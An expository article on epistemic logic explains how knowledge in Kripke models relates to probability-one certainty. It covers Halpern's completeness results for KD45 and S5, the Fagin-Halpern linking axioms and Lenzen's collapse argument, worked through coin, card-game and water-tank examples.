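# Knowledge and Probability-One Certainty in Epistemic Logic

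## What do "know" and "certain" mean in a possible-worlds model?

Epistemic logic, which studies reasoning about knowledge and belief, usually models knowledge with a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. An agent knows a claim φ, written Kφ, if φ is true in every world she considers possible. If we also give each world a probability, we can call her certain of φ when the worlds where φ is true have a total probability of one. In many models, she knows exactly the claims she is certain of. The two definitions differ when she considers a world possible but that world has probability zero. If φ is false only in that world, she is certain of φ but does not know it.

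Georg Henrik von Wright raised the idea of a formal logic of knowledge in 1951, and Jaakko Hintikka gave it its first book-length treatment in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), according to the historical notes in *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995). Hintikka explained what a person knows through the range of situations compatible with her information. Economists and game theorists have their own version, which goes back to Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Aumann proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their updated probabilities for some event are common knowledge (both know them, both know that both know them, and so on), then those updated probabilities must be equal. A model for that theorem has to represent both knowledge and probability.

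Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist then at IBM, compared knowledge and certainty directly in *The Relationship Between Knowledge, Belief, and Certainty* (1989). He measured the strength of an agent's belief in a claim by the probability she gives it, and defined certainty as belief with probability one. He then asked how closely certainty resembles knowledge. Gaifman (1986) and Frisch and Haddawy (1988) had already looked at related questions. Halpern presented the report at the 1989 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence and published a journal version in 1991, which his *Errata* (1999) corrected.

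### Worlds, events and knowledge

Suppose an agent has tossed a coin and not yet looked at it. Three worlds are enough to model her situation: in h the coin shows heads, in t it shows tails, and in e it landed on its edge. An event is a set of worlds, and it stands for the claim that is true in exactly those worlds. "Heads or tails" is the event {h, t}. Negating a claim gives the set of all the other worlds, so "neither heads nor tails" is {e}. The event for "φ and ψ" is the overlap between the events for φ and ψ. As Fagin and colleagues point out, the model has to include everything relevant to the problem, but it can leave out details such as the colour of the table under the coin.

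Worlds alone do not settle what anyone knows. For that the model needs an accessibility relation, R, which is a set of ordered pairs of worlds. The pair (w, v) belongs to R, or wRv for short, when the agent in world w considers world v possible. World v is then accessible from w. Logicians call the whole package (the worlds, the relation, and a record of which basic claims are true where) a Kripke model. Its clause for knowledge is this:

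> Kφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world v such that wRv.

Someone walking through San Francisco on a sunny day, with no news from London, considers possible only worlds where San Francisco is sunny. London is rainy in some of these worlds and sunny in others, so she knows the weather in San Francisco but not in London. If she hears from a reliable source that London is sunny, she rules out the worlds where it is raining there, and she knows more because fewer worlds remain.

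Which worlds are accessible can depend on which world is actual. Fagin and colleagues use the example of a deck of three cards, A, B and C. Two players take one card each, and the remaining card lies face down. The deal (A, B) is the one in which the first player holds A and the second holds B, and there are six possible deals. In (A, B), the first player considers (A, B) and (A, C) possible, so she knows that her opponent holds B or C but not which. In (B, A), the worlds accessible to her are (B, A) and (B, C). The six deals therefore fall into three pairs for her, one for each card she might hold.

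Such a sorting is a partition, which divides the worlds into non-overlapping cells that together include every world. Aumann's approach dispenses with formulas and defines knowledge directly on events. If P(w) is the cell that contains w, the agent knows event E at w exactly when P(w) lies wholly inside E. The event that she knows E is then the union of all the cells inside E. A partition carries the same information as an accessibility relation that is reflexive (every world is linked to itself), symmetric (every link runs both ways) and transitive (if w is linked to v and v to u, then w is linked to u).

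The agent with the coin has not looked and rules nothing out, so her partition has a single cell, {h, t, e}. She does not know "heads or tails", because e is accessible and the claim is false there. If a reliable friend had told her only whether the coin was lying flat, her cells would have been {h, t} and {e}. In world h she would then have known "heads or tails" but not "heads".

Roughly, Kφ means that φ follows from the agent's information. The clause does not mention reasons, evidence or justification. Philosophers have long worked with a richer idea, on which knowledge is at least justified true belief, and Halpern and colleagues (2009) concede that formal epistemic logic has contributed very little to the study of that idea.

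### Probability and certainty

To define certainty, add a probability function pr, which gives each world a number no smaller than zero, with all the numbers summing to one. The probability of an event is the sum over the worlds in it. In the running example, pr(h) = 1/2, pr(t) = 1/2 and pr(e) = 0. The clause for certainty is:

> Cert φ is true at w if and only if the set of worlds where φ is true has probability one.

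If all worlds share one probability function, the agent is certain of the same things in every world. Halpern also allows each world to have its own probability function, which is useful when the probabilities themselves are uncertain. For instance, a coin may be either fair or biased, so that heads has probability 1/2 in some worlds and 1/3 in others. The clause for certainty at w then uses w's own function.

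An equivalent condition for certainty resembles the one for knowledge. Call the set of worlds with positive probability the support. If φ is false at some world v in the support, the worlds where φ is true have total probability at most 1 − pr(v), which is less than one, so the agent is not certain of φ. If φ is true throughout the support, the worlds where it is false have total probability zero, so the agent is certain of φ. Hence Cert φ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world in the support. Knowledge and certainty both require truth at every world in a set, which is the set of accessible worlds for K and the support for Cert. The argument requires that the probability of a set of worlds be the sum of the probabilities of its members, and Halpern's basic models accordingly have either finitely many worlds or a countable infinity of them (as many as there are whole numbers).

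Applied to "heads or tails", the two clauses give these results:

| Actual world | Probability | "Heads or tails" | Cert ("heads or tails") | K ("heads or tails") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h (heads) | 1/2 | true | true | false |
| t (tails) | 1/2 | true | true | false |
| e (edge) | 0 | false | true | false |

In all three worlds, the agent is certain that the coin shows heads or tails but does not know it. In the third, where the coin is on its edge, she is wrong. She also considers it possible that the coin is on its edge while being certain that it is not. This sounds odd in English but is consistent in the model, because "considers possible" means that such a world is accessible to her, whatever its probability.

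The gap between certainty and knowledge depends on the edge having a probability of exactly zero. If the edge has one chance in a million and the rest is split evenly between heads and tails, "heads or tails" has a probability of 0.999999, and the agent is neither certain of it nor knows it. This is probably a better model of a real coin, but the original example shows how the definitions differ using only three worlds. The definitions also do not tie the support to the accessible worlds, so a modeller could give positive probability to a world the agent does not consider possible. The agent could then know things she was not certain of. Ruling this out requires an axiom linking knowledge and certainty.

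### Probability one and feeling sure

Outside these models, "certain" has several senses, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* distinguishes three. Objective certainty belongs to claims that could not have been false. Epistemic certainty depends on how good a person's epistemic position is, for example on her evidence. Psychological certainty is an attitude that a person may take without good reason. Cert, in Halpern's reading, concerns the agent's subjective probabilities, so it is closest to psychological certainty. Cert still differs from the feeling of being sure. A person can be certain that 2 + 2 = 4 while not thinking about arithmetic and feeling nothing about it, and it is far from clear that feelings of conviction have a maximum strength that probability one could represent.

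An older way to give the number a meaning uses betting. Bruno de Finetti took a person's degree of belief in a claim to be the price she regards as fair for a bet that pays one unit if the claim is true. Someone who thinks 80 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar has degree of belief 0.8. On this account, someone who gives a claim probability one is ready to take any bet on it that could bring a gain, however much she would lose if the claim were false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people are certain in this sense of few of the things they would ordinarily call certain, because they hesitate when the stakes grow. Philosophers who model rational belief with probabilities can accept this if they concede that their notion of certainty is technical and need not match the ordinary one.

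Everyday English reverses this ranking, since "I know it for certain" is a stronger statement than "I know it", whereas the agent with the coin is certain but does not know. Philosophers also dispute what certainty is and whether knowledge requires it, but that dispute is separate from the one about the two clauses.

### Five axioms and three logics

Logicians compare notions of knowledge by the axioms they satisfy. Each of the last four axioms below corresponds to a condition on the accessibility relation.

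| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Condition on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | (Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → Kψ | She knows what follows from what she knows | none |
| T | Kφ → φ | What she knows is true | reflexive: every world is accessible from itself |
| D | ¬K(false) | She does not know a contradiction | serial: from every world, some world is accessible |
| 4 | Kφ → KKφ | If she knows something, she knows that she knows it | transitive: if wRv and vRu, then wRu |
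| 5 | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | If she does not know something, she knows that she does not | Euclidean: if wRv and wRu, then vRu |

The letter K names both the knowledge operator and an axiom, which states that an agent who knows φ and φ → ψ also knows ψ. The axiom holds in every Kripke model because if φ and φ → ψ are both true at all accessible worlds, then ψ is too. Under an accompanying rule, the agent knows everything that is true at every world of the model. Together, the axiom and the rule describe a perfect reasoner, which is a heavy idealization.

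If R is reflexive, the actual world is among the accessible ones, so whatever is true at all accessible worlds is true at the actual world, and T holds. Fagin and colleagues illustrate its failure with a father, Fred, who refuses to consider it possible that his son Harry takes drugs. If Harry does take them, the actual world is not accessible to Fred, and by the truth clause he "knows" that Harry does not take drugs, which is false. Many philosophers use T to distinguish knowledge from belief, and would say that Fred merely believes this. D is a weaker requirement than T, and every reflexive relation meets it.

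Axioms 4 and 5 concern introspection. For axiom 4, suppose φ is true at every world accessible from w. If R is transitive, any world two steps from w is also one step away, so φ is true there too, and the agent knows that she knows φ. For axiom 5, suppose she does not know φ at w, so φ is false at some accessible world u. If R is Euclidean, u is accessible from every world v that is accessible from w. She therefore does not know φ at any such v, so she knows at w that she does not know φ.

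Fred also gives an example in which 5 fails. His wife Harriet told him she was going to visit her friend Alice, and he has forgotten. Suppose he considers two worlds possible, the actual one and one in which she said she was visiting her brother Bob. Harriet had just quarrelled with Bob, so Fred would have remembered if she had named him. From the Bob world, then, only that world is accessible. In the actual world, Fred does not know that she said she was visiting Bob. But he considers a world possible in which he does know it, so he does not know that he does not know it. T and 4 still hold in this model.

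The standard systems combine these axioms. S4 consists of K, T and 4, and S5 adds 5. KD45 consists of K, D, 4 and 5, so it requires only consistency where S5 requires truth. A reflexive and Euclidean relation is also symmetric and transitive, so the models for S5 are exactly those whose relation partitions the worlds. Halpern notes that S5 has been used to analyse distributed computer systems, S4 in work by Moore, and KD45 for knowledge bases, whose contents need not be true. Philosophers have argued over these axioms for decades, and against 5 in particular. Fagin and colleagues do not choose one system, and hold that the right notion of knowledge depends on the application.

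The match between axioms and conditions holds for frames, which are models without the record of which basic claims are true at which worlds. A single model can satisfy an axiom even if its accessibility relation doesn't meet the matching condition. For example, if the same basic claims are true at two worlds and only the second is accessible from either, the relation is not reflexive, but T still holds because the same formulas are true at both worlds.

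For a single agent, KD45 can be modeled with a fixed, non-empty set of worlds that the agent considers possible whichever world is real. The real world may lie outside this set, whereas in S5 it always lies inside. The coin example fits KD45 if we take the support {h, t} as the set. The edge lies outside it, so when the coin lands on its edge, the agent falsely believes that it landed heads or tails, which KD45 permits and S5 forbids. Halpern proved that KD45 is the complete logic of certainty when the same probability function applies at every world.

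## Which axioms does certainty obey?

By Halpern's theorem, KD45 with Cert in place of K is sound and complete for the class of all models with finitely or countably many worlds and a single probability function. Sound means that every formula the system proves is valid, or true at every world of every model in the class. Complete means that the system proves every valid formula. The theorem covers only formulas built from basic claims, "not", "and" and Cert. One Cert may appear inside another, but the formulas mention no probability other than one.

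Frisch and Haddawy (1988), in *Probability as a Modal Operator*, use a coin that must land heads or tails to explain why probability one behaves like necessity. If "heads or tails" is true, then "heads" is true or "tails" is true. But "heads or tails" can have probability one when neither "heads" nor "tails" does, just as it can be necessary when neither of them is. Probability one therefore behaves like truth in every world of a set, rather than like plain truth. Frisch and Haddawy credit the idea to Nicholas Rescher, who in 1962 treated probability one as necessity and arrived at S5 for finite sets of possibilities. Halpern's theorems show when the logic of probability one is S5 and when it is KD45.

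### One probability function for every world

We prove soundness by checking each axiom. For K, suppose the agent is certain of φ and of φ → ψ. The worlds where φ is false have total probability zero, and so do the worlds where φ → ψ is false. ψ is true at every other world, so the worlds where ψ is false also have total probability zero, and she is certain of ψ. For D, a contradiction is true at no world, and the empty set has probability zero, so she is never certain of a contradiction.

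Axioms 4 and 5 hold because the model has a single probability function, so Cert φ is true either at every world or at none. If it is true at every world, the event "she is certain of φ" has probability one, so she is certain that she is certain. If it is true at none, the event "she is not certain of φ" has probability one, so she is certain that she is not certain. Her full introspection is built into the model, because her probabilities are the same at every world.

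Only T is missing, and the coin on its edge is a counterexample to it.

To prove completeness, we have to show that whenever KD45 does not prove a formula φ, some probability model makes φ false. The proof starts from the corresponding result for K, which Fagin and colleagues prove in *Completeness and Complexity*, a chapter of *Reasoning About Knowledge*. They build a model whose worlds are consistent sets of formulas, each as large as it can be, so each world contains either ψ or ¬ψ for every formula ψ. World W is accessible from world V when W contains every ψ for which V contains Kψ. Axioms D, 4 and 5 make this relation serial, transitive and Euclidean. In this model a formula is true at a world exactly when it belongs to that world. If KD45 does not prove φ, then ¬φ is consistent with the axioms, so some world contains ¬φ, and φ is false there.

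This model is infinite, but a finite one also works, and it is much simpler when there is only one agent. Let s be the world where φ is false, and let B be the set of worlds accessible from s.

- B is not empty, because the relation is serial.
- Every world in B is accessible from every world in B, because the relation is Euclidean.
- No world outside B is accessible from a world in B, because the relation is transitive.

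We can therefore throw away everything except s and B, which leaves the simple single-agent form of a KD45 model.

We give each of the n worlds in B probability 1/n, and give s probability zero if it lies outside B. The support is then B, so Cert ψ is true exactly when ψ is true throughout B, which is also the condition for Kψ. By induction on formulas, each formula has the same truth value whether we write K or Cert. So φ is also false at s in the probability model and therefore not valid. For example, KD45 does not prove Cert p → p, and this formula is false at s in a model with two worlds. There, p is true at the world with probability one and false at s, which has probability zero.

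### Where false certainties can occur

In the coin model the agent is wrong only at the edge world, which has probability zero. Halpern shows that the same is true of every model in this class. Suppose that at world s she is certain of some φ that is false there. Because she is certain of φ, the worlds where φ is false have total probability zero. World s is one of them, so its own probability is zero. Hence every world with a false certainty has probability zero. There are at most countably many such worlds, so together they have probability zero too. (With uncountably many worlds, adding up single worlds no longer gives the probability of a set, and this last step needs more care.)

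The converse is not quite true. Suppose we add a fourth world to the coin model, also with probability zero, where the coin shows heads and every basic claim has the same truth value as at h. At that world, the agent has no false certainty that a formula could express. The exception disappears if we speak of events instead of formulas, because the event "the actual world is some other one" has probability one but is false at the fourth world.

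Halpern takes the result to mean that the agent's beliefs are almost surely correct. But the probability function is the agent's own, so "almost surely" describes how likely she thinks she is to be wrong, which may differ from how often she is wrong. Someone who gives probability one to the claim that the earth is six thousand years old is certain of something false. This is consistent with the theorem because she gives the actual world probability zero. The result would be much more reassuring if the probabilities were objective chances, since the chance of her having a false certainty would then be zero.

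Halpern's second completeness theorem shows that S5 is sound and complete for Cert in models without null worlds, where every world has positive probability. T holds in these models because the agent can't be certain of anything false. If the agent is certain of φ, the worlds where φ is false have total probability zero. No world has probability zero, so φ must be true at every world, including the actual one. Completeness holds because any formula that S5 does not prove is false somewhere in a finite model where every world is accessible from every other, and we can give each of its n worlds probability 1/n. The theorem also covers countably infinite models, since the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on are all positive and sum to one.

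Rescher's S5 therefore fits probability one when every possibility has positive probability. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) also defines knowledge as probability one and obtains T, 4 and 5. These axioms can all hold only if the agent is never in a world to which she gives probability zero.

### How S5 and KD45 fit together

The two theorems yield a third:

> φ is provable in S5 if and only if Cert φ is valid in all models with one probability function.

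Suppose S5 proves φ. Deleting the null worlds from any model does not change the truth value of any formula at the remaining worlds, because certainty depends only on the support. The smaller model has no null worlds, so φ is true throughout it. So φ is true throughout the original model's support, and the agent is certain of it. Now suppose S5 does not prove φ. Then φ is false at some world in some model without null worlds. That world has positive probability, so the agent is not certain of φ.

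Since KD45 is complete, the theorem is equivalent to the claim that S5 proves φ exactly when KD45 proves Cert φ. Halpern suspected that experts already knew this, but he could find no published proof. Gaifman had obtained a result similar to the probabilistic version in 1986, for models in which an expert's probabilities may vary from world to world while the agent's stay fixed.

KD45 does not prove the T axiom, Cert φ → φ, but it does prove Cert(Cert φ → φ). The agent may be certain of something false, yet she is certain that if she is certain of φ, then φ is true. When the coin is on its edge, she is wrongly certain both that it shows heads or tails and that she is not mistaken about this. An agent whose certainties obey only KD45 is thus certain that they obey S5, and she cannot find out by introspection alone that they do not.

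### Nested certainties and nested probabilities

Since Cert φ is true either everywhere or nowhere, putting one Cert inside another never produces a new claim. Halpern's proof uses five equivalences, which hold in every model with one probability function:

- Cert(φ ∧ ψ) is equivalent to Cert φ ∧ Cert ψ.
- Cert Cert φ is equivalent to Cert φ.
- Cert ¬Cert φ is equivalent to ¬Cert φ.
- Cert(φ ∨ Cert ψ) is equivalent to Cert φ ∨ Cert ψ.
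- Cert(φ ∨ ¬Cert ψ) is equivalent to Cert φ ∨ ¬Cert ψ.

The fourth is typical. If Cert ψ is true everywhere, both sides are true. If it is true nowhere, "φ or Cert ψ" is true at exactly the worlds where φ is, and both sides are equivalent to Cert φ. To remove nesting from a formula, we start with an innermost Cert that has another Cert inside it. We rewrite what it governs as a conjunction of disjunctions, split the conjunction with the first equivalence, and move the inner Certs out with the others. Halpern's sample formula ¬q ∧ Cert(¬Cert p ∧ Cert q) becomes ¬q ∧ ¬Cert p ∧ Cert q, meaning that q is false and the agent is certain of q but not of p.

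The corresponding fact about K holds in both KD45 and S5. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) uses it to work out which claims nobody could know or believe.

Halpern contrasts this with statements about other probabilities. Suppose a weatherman says that rain is likely, but he has been wrong far more often than right. A listener might give probability below 1/3 to the claim that rain is at least 1/2 likely. Halpern says that no formula without nesting is equivalent to this one, which is correct only if the probabilities can vary from world to world. If every world has the same probability function, "rain is at least 1/2 likely" is true everywhere or nowhere, so its probability is one or zero. That probability is below 1/3 exactly when rain is less than 1/2 likely, which can be written without nesting. The weatherman example is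 different because the inner probability is the weatherman's and the outer one is the listener's.

Two models show that nested probability formulas can express more than unnested ones when the agent's probabilities vary between worlds. Each model has a world h, where a coin shows heads, and a world t, where it shows tails. The actual world is h, where the agent gives heads probability 1/4. In the first model, she also gives heads probability 1/4 at t, so "heads is at least 1/2 likely" is false at both worlds and has probability zero. In the second model, she gives heads probability one at t, so the claim is true there and has probability 3/4 at h. At h, heads is true and has probability 1/4 in both models, so every unnested formula about heads has the same truth value in both. But the nested formula "the probability that heads is at least 1/2 likely is below 1/3" is true at h in the first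 model and false in the second, so no unnested formula about heads is equivalent to it.

Samet (1997), in *On the Triviality of High-Order Probabilistic Beliefs*, shows that if an agent is always certain of her own probabilities, her probabilities for ordinary facts determine all her probabilities about her probabilities. These higher-order probabilities therefore add information only when she can be unsure of her own probabilities.

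### Letting probabilities vary by world

Suppose now that each world s has its own probability function, pr_s, so the support can vary between worlds. Halpern's support relation links s to t when the agent in s gives t positive probability, written pr_s(t) > 0. By the same argument as for a single function, Cert φ is true at s exactly when φ is true at every world t with pr_s(t) > 0. This is the clause for K with the support relation in place of accessibility. We can therefore turn any probability model into a knowledge model by keeping its worlds and basic facts and using the support relation as the accessibility relation. Every formula about certainty then has the same truth value in the probability model as the matching formula about knowledge has in the knowledge model.

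The conditions that gave axioms for knowledge now give axioms for certainty:

| Axiom for certainty | Condition on the support relation | In terms of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| D: ¬Cert(false) | serial | always met, since the probabilities at each world sum to one |
| T: Cert φ → φ | reflexive | each world gives itself positive probability |
| 4: Cert φ → Cert Cert φ | transitive | if s gives t positive probability and t gives u positive probability, so does s |
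| 5: ¬Cert φ → Cert ¬Cert φ | Euclidean | if s gives both t and u positive probability, then t gives u positive probability |

Halpern proves that any system combining K with some of these axioms is sound and complete for the matching class of models, provided that it includes D or T. The proviso is needed because D is valid in every probability model, so a system that cannot prove D is incomplete. Completeness again follows from the result for knowledge. Given a finite knowledge model with a serial relation, we can assign each world a uniform probability distribution over the worlds accessible from it. The support relation is then the original accessibility relation, so no truth values change. S4 and several weaker systems are therefore logics of certainty, as are S5 and KD45.

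Certainty can now satisfy T without satisfying 4. Suppose a woman judges by eye whether a water tank is empty, half full or full, and her estimate is never off by more than one step. If the tank is empty, she gives probability 1/2 each to empty and half full. If it is full, she gives 1/2 each to half full and full. If it is half full, she gives 1/3 to each level. Let φ be the claim that the tank is not full.

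| Actual level | Probability of empty / half full / full | φ | Cert φ | Probability of Cert φ | Cert Cert φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | true | true | 1/2 | false |
| half full | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | true | false | 1/3 | false |
| full | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | false | false | 0 | false |

At each world, she gives that world positive probability, so she is never certain of anything false, and T holds for every claim. Axiom 4 fails when the tank is empty. She is then certain that it is not full (φ), but she gives probability 1/2 to its being half full, in which case she would not be certain of φ. The support relation is not transitive, because she gives "half full" positive probability when the tank is empty and "full" positive probability when it is half full, but gives "full" probability zero when it is empty. Axiom 5 fails when the tank is half full. She is then not certain of φ,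 but she gives probability 1/3 to the tank's being empty, in which case she would be.

Frisch and Haddawy found that axiom 5 fails for a different reason. In their example, a bag contains two double-headed coins, three fair ones and five double-tailed ones, and someone draws a coin and tosses it. Heads has probability 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the drawer is not certain of tails. But she gives probability 0.5 to having drawn a coin for which tails has probability one. If we write Cert for probability one in both cases, she is not certain of tails and not certain that she is not certain. However, the outer Cert is about the drawer's probabilities and the inner one is about the coin's chances, so she need not be unsure of her own mind. Frisch and Haddawy match their logic with D4, which has axioms D and 4 but not 5. Halpern credits them only with showing that these axioms are sound, and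 reports that their logic needs a new probability function for each further level of nesting.

These models also satisfy Miller's principle, which links an agent's probability for a claim to the probabilities she gives to that claim's having various probabilities. Samet (2000) says in *Quantified Beliefs and Believed Quantities* that Halpern's 1999 correction concerned an axiom of this kind.

### Same axioms, different operators

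Certainty without null worlds can differ from knowledge, even though both obey S5. Suppose that in the game with three cards, the first player's probability function gives each of the six deals 1/6, whichever deal is actual. Her knowledge obeys S5, and so does her certainty, because no deal has probability zero. In the deal (A, B) she holds card A, so she knows that her opponent does not. But the opponent holds A in two of the six deals, so the probability that he does not is only 2/3, and she is not certain of it. This is the reverse of the coin example, where the agent was certain of something she did not know.

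The problem is that the probabilities describe the player before she looked at her card. If we let them vary with the deal, she can assign probability 1/2 to each of the two deals compatible with her card. Her support at each deal is then the set of deals she considers possible, and she is certain of exactly what she knows. Her certainty already obeyed S5 without this change.

Completeness theorems can show that two operators have the same valid formulas, but the operators can still differ on particular claims at particular worlds. Halpern's match between individual models does not rule out such differences either, because it builds the accessibility relation out of the probabilities. *Modal Semantics for Reasoning with Probability and Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and treats the accessibility relation as dispensable, on the ground that the probability function already contains it. This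 works for an agent who considers possible exactly the worlds to which she gives positive probability. In the coin model, however, it would delete the link to the edge world, and with it the only difference between what the agent knows and what she is certain of. None of the systems so far can express that difference, or even the principle that she is certain of whatever she knows, because none has formulas that contain both K and Cert.

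## Which axioms link knowledge and certainty, and can all of them hold?

Fagin and Halpern's *Reasoning about knowledge and probability* (1994; corrigendum 1998) puts both operators into one language and one kind of model. Each model has a set of worlds and gives each agent an accessibility relation and, at every world, a probability space. Fagin and Halpern take the relation to be a partition because they mainly have distributed computer systems in mind. The probability space consists of a sample space, which is the set of worlds the agent's probabilities are about; a family of measurable sets, which are the parts of the sample space that have a probability; and the probabilities themselves.

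Here w(φ) is the agent's probability for φ, and Cert φ is short for w(φ) = 1. The language contains inequalities such as w(φ) ≥ 1/2 and w(φ) ≥ 2w(ψ), and K can be applied to any of them. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (Tomović, Ognjanović and Doder 2019) extends the logic to quantifiers and infinitely many agents. It gives a simple example of a mixed formula, in which an agent considers two scenarios possible, and φ has probability 1/2 in one and 1/4 in the other. She knows that the probability of φ is at least 1/4, but not what it is.

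The basic logic combines S5 for K with the laws of probability and some rules for handling inequalities. One law is that w(φ ∧ ψ) and w(φ ∧ ¬ψ) add up to w(φ). No axiom mentions K and w together, so the logic allows an agent to know φ while giving it probability zero. Fagin and Halpern add conditions on the models to exclude such cases.

### Four conditions and their axioms

| Condition | What it requires of the model | Axiom |
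|---|---|---|
| Consistency | every world in the agent's sample space is accessible to her | Kφ → Cert φ |
| State-determined probability | she has the same probability space at all the worlds accessible to her | whatever is true of her own probabilities, she knows |
| Uniformity | she has the same probability space at all the worlds in her sample space | whatever is true of her own probabilities, she is certain of |
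| Objectivity | at each world, all agents have the same probability space | whatever is true of one agent's probabilities is true of every other's |

Adding any one or more of these axioms to the basic logic gives a system that is sound and complete for the models that meet the corresponding conditions. In the second and third rows, "whatever is true of her own probabilities" covers both inequalities about those probabilities and the negations of those inequalities.

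The axiom for consistency is the entailment axiom. If φ is true at every accessible world, and the sample space contains only accessible worlds, then φ is true throughout the sample space and has probability one. The three-card game from the last section violates consistency if the first player's probabilities ignore the card she holds, so she could know that her opponent did not hold A without being certain of it. Strictly, the axiom requires only the support to be accessible, so the sample space can include an inaccessible world with probability zero. If an inaccessible world has positive probability, the agent knows that it is not the actual world but is not certain of this.

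State-determined probability holds in that version of the game, since the player has the same probabilities at every deal. It also holds if she gives 1/2 to each of the two deals compatible with her card, and then consistency holds too. When state-determined probability holds, she knows whether she is certain of φ. State-determined probability and consistency together imply uniformity, because every world in her sample space is accessible to her and she has the same probabilities at every accessible world.

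Uniformity can also hold without state-determined probability. Perry, in *Probability in Epistemic Knowledge*, retells an example of Fagin and Halpern's that combines a fair coin with an input bit, 0 or 1, whose value has no known probability. An agent who has seen neither the coin nor the bit considers four worlds possible, one for each combination of the two. If all four worlds make up one sample space, "heads" has probability 1/2, but "the bit is 1" is not measurable. Now suppose she wins if the coin shows heads and the bit is 1, or tails and the bit is 0. She has a 1/2 chance of winning whatever the bit is, yet "she wins" is not measurable either. Fagin and Halpern assign such an event its inner measure, the probability of the largest measurable set inside it. Here that set is empty, so the inner measure is zero.

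We can recover the even chance by splitting the worlds according to the bit. When the bit is 1, the sample space contains only the two worlds with bit 1, each with probability 1/2, and likewise for bit 0. Winning then has probability 1/2 at all four worlds, so she knows that it does. Consistency and uniformity hold, but state-determined probability fails, because her sample space varies across the four worlds, all of which she considers possible. Oddly, when the bit is 1, "the bit is 1" has probability one, so by definition she is certain of it, although she does not know the bit. The probabilities are those of an observer who has seen the bit. Anyone who wants Cert to describe the agent's own attitude therefore has a reason to require state-determined probability as well.

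Objectivity suits public chances, such as the toss of a fair coin in front of everybody, but it does not fit well with private information. In the deal (A, B), the first player considers (A, B) and (A, C) possible, while the second considers (A, B) and (C, B) possible. By consistency, each player's sample space lies within her own accessible set. If they share one sample space, it lies in the overlap, which contains only (A, B). Both players would then be certain of the actual deal, which neither of them knows. Consistency, objectivity and state-determined probability cannot all hold in this game, because state-determined probability requires the first player to have the same sample space at (A, B) and (A, C), while the same reasoning at (A, C) gives her one that contains only (A, C). Aumann does not impose objectivity when he models knowledge and belief in games, but gives each player her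 own partition and, at each state, her own probability distribution.

### When does certainty bring knowledge?

Consistency takes us from knowledge to certainty. In a model with countably many worlds, there is an equally simple condition for going the other way:

At a world w, Cert φ → Kφ holds for every event φ if and only if the agent at w gives positive probability to every world accessible from w.

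If every accessible world has positive probability, then an agent who is certain of φ also knows φ, because φ is true at every world with positive probability and therefore at every accessible world. Now suppose some accessible world v has probability zero, and let φ be the event that contains every world except v. The agent is certain of φ because it has probability one, but she does not know it because it is false at v. In the coin model, v is the edge world and φ is "heads or tails".

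If consistency holds as well, the accessible worlds are exactly the support, and the agent knows φ if and only if she is certain of φ. *Epistemic Probability Logic Simplified*, by van Eijck and Schwarzentruber, builds this equivalence into its models. Each agent has a partition and a lottery, a function that gives every world a positive rational number, so no accessible world is null. Such a model cannot represent the agent in the coin example, who is certain but does not know. We must either give the edge world a small positive weight, which takes away her certainty, or leave it out, which gives her knowledge.

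### Lenzen's argument

The entailment axiom has a companion that many people find just as natural. Somebody who is certain that the bank is open on Saturday does not normally think of herself as merely certain. From her point of view, she knows that it is open. The positive certainty axiom captures this:

> Cert φ → Cert Kφ

In 1978 the philosopher Wolfgang Lenzen showed that the two axioms cause problems when knowledge obeys S5. Halpern sets out the argument in *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* (1996) to find its weakest premise. He writes B for belief, by which he means belief with probability one. Besides S5 and the two linking axioms, the argument assumes only that nobody is certain of both a claim and its negation. Suppose that an agent is certain of p and that p is false.

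1. By positive certainty, she is certain that she knows p: Cert Kp.
2. Since p is false and knowledge is true (axiom T), she does not know p: ¬Kp.
3. By axiom 5, she knows that she does not know p: K¬Kp.
4. By the entailment axiom, she is certain that she does not know p: Cert ¬Kp.
5. Steps 1 and 4 make her certain of a claim and of its negation, which the consistency of certainty forbids.

So nobody can be certain of anything false. This is already hard to accept, since an ordinary notion of certainty has to allow for mistakes.

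A small change to the argument gives a stronger result. The argument uses the falsity of p only in step 2, to derive ¬Kp. If we assume ¬Kp from the start, whether or not p is true, the other steps lead to the same contradiction. Hence an agent who is certain of p knows p. The entailment axiom gives the converse, so certainty and knowledge are equivalent. This version does not use axiom T, so allowing false knowledge would not prevent the collapse. Axiom 5 is the part of S5 that causes it.

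We can also see the collapse in the models. With countably many worlds, positive certainty holds at w for every event exactly when no accessibility link leads out of the support. That is, if the agent at w gives positive probability to t, she also gives positive probability to every world accessible from t. To see that this condition is necessary, let φ be the support at w. She is certain of φ, so by the axiom she is certain of Kφ. Kφ is therefore true at every world in the support, so every world accessible from one of them is also in the support. The condition is sufficient because if she is certain of φ, then φ is true throughout the support, and if no link leads out of the support, Kφ is true throughout it too.

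We now also assume that accessibility partitions the worlds and that the entailment axiom holds. Some world t has positive probability at w, and by entailment t is accessible from w. Then t and w lie in the same cell, so the same worlds are accessible from both. By positive certainty, all of these worlds have positive probability at w. No accessible world has probability zero, so K and Cert coincide. All the axioms can therefore hold together, but only in models where the two operators are equivalent, such as van Eijck and Schwarzentruber's.

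### What the coin model gives up

In the coin model, knowledge obeys S5 and certainty is consistent, as it is in every probability model. The entailment axiom holds because the support {h, t} lies inside the agent's single cell. Positive certainty must therefore be the premise that fails. The agent is certain that the coin landed heads or tails, since that has probability one. But she knows it at none of the three worlds, so the proposition that she knows it has probability zero, and she is certain that she does not know it.

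Suppose that knowledge obeys S5 and that the entailment axiom holds, so an agent is certain of whatever she knows. If she knows φ, she knows that she knows it, and so she is certain that she knows it. If she does not know φ, she knows that too, and so she is certain that she does not know it. Her probability for knowing φ is therefore always one or zero. She can't be 90 per cent confident that she knows something, and whenever she is certain of φ without knowing it, she assigns probability zero to knowing it.

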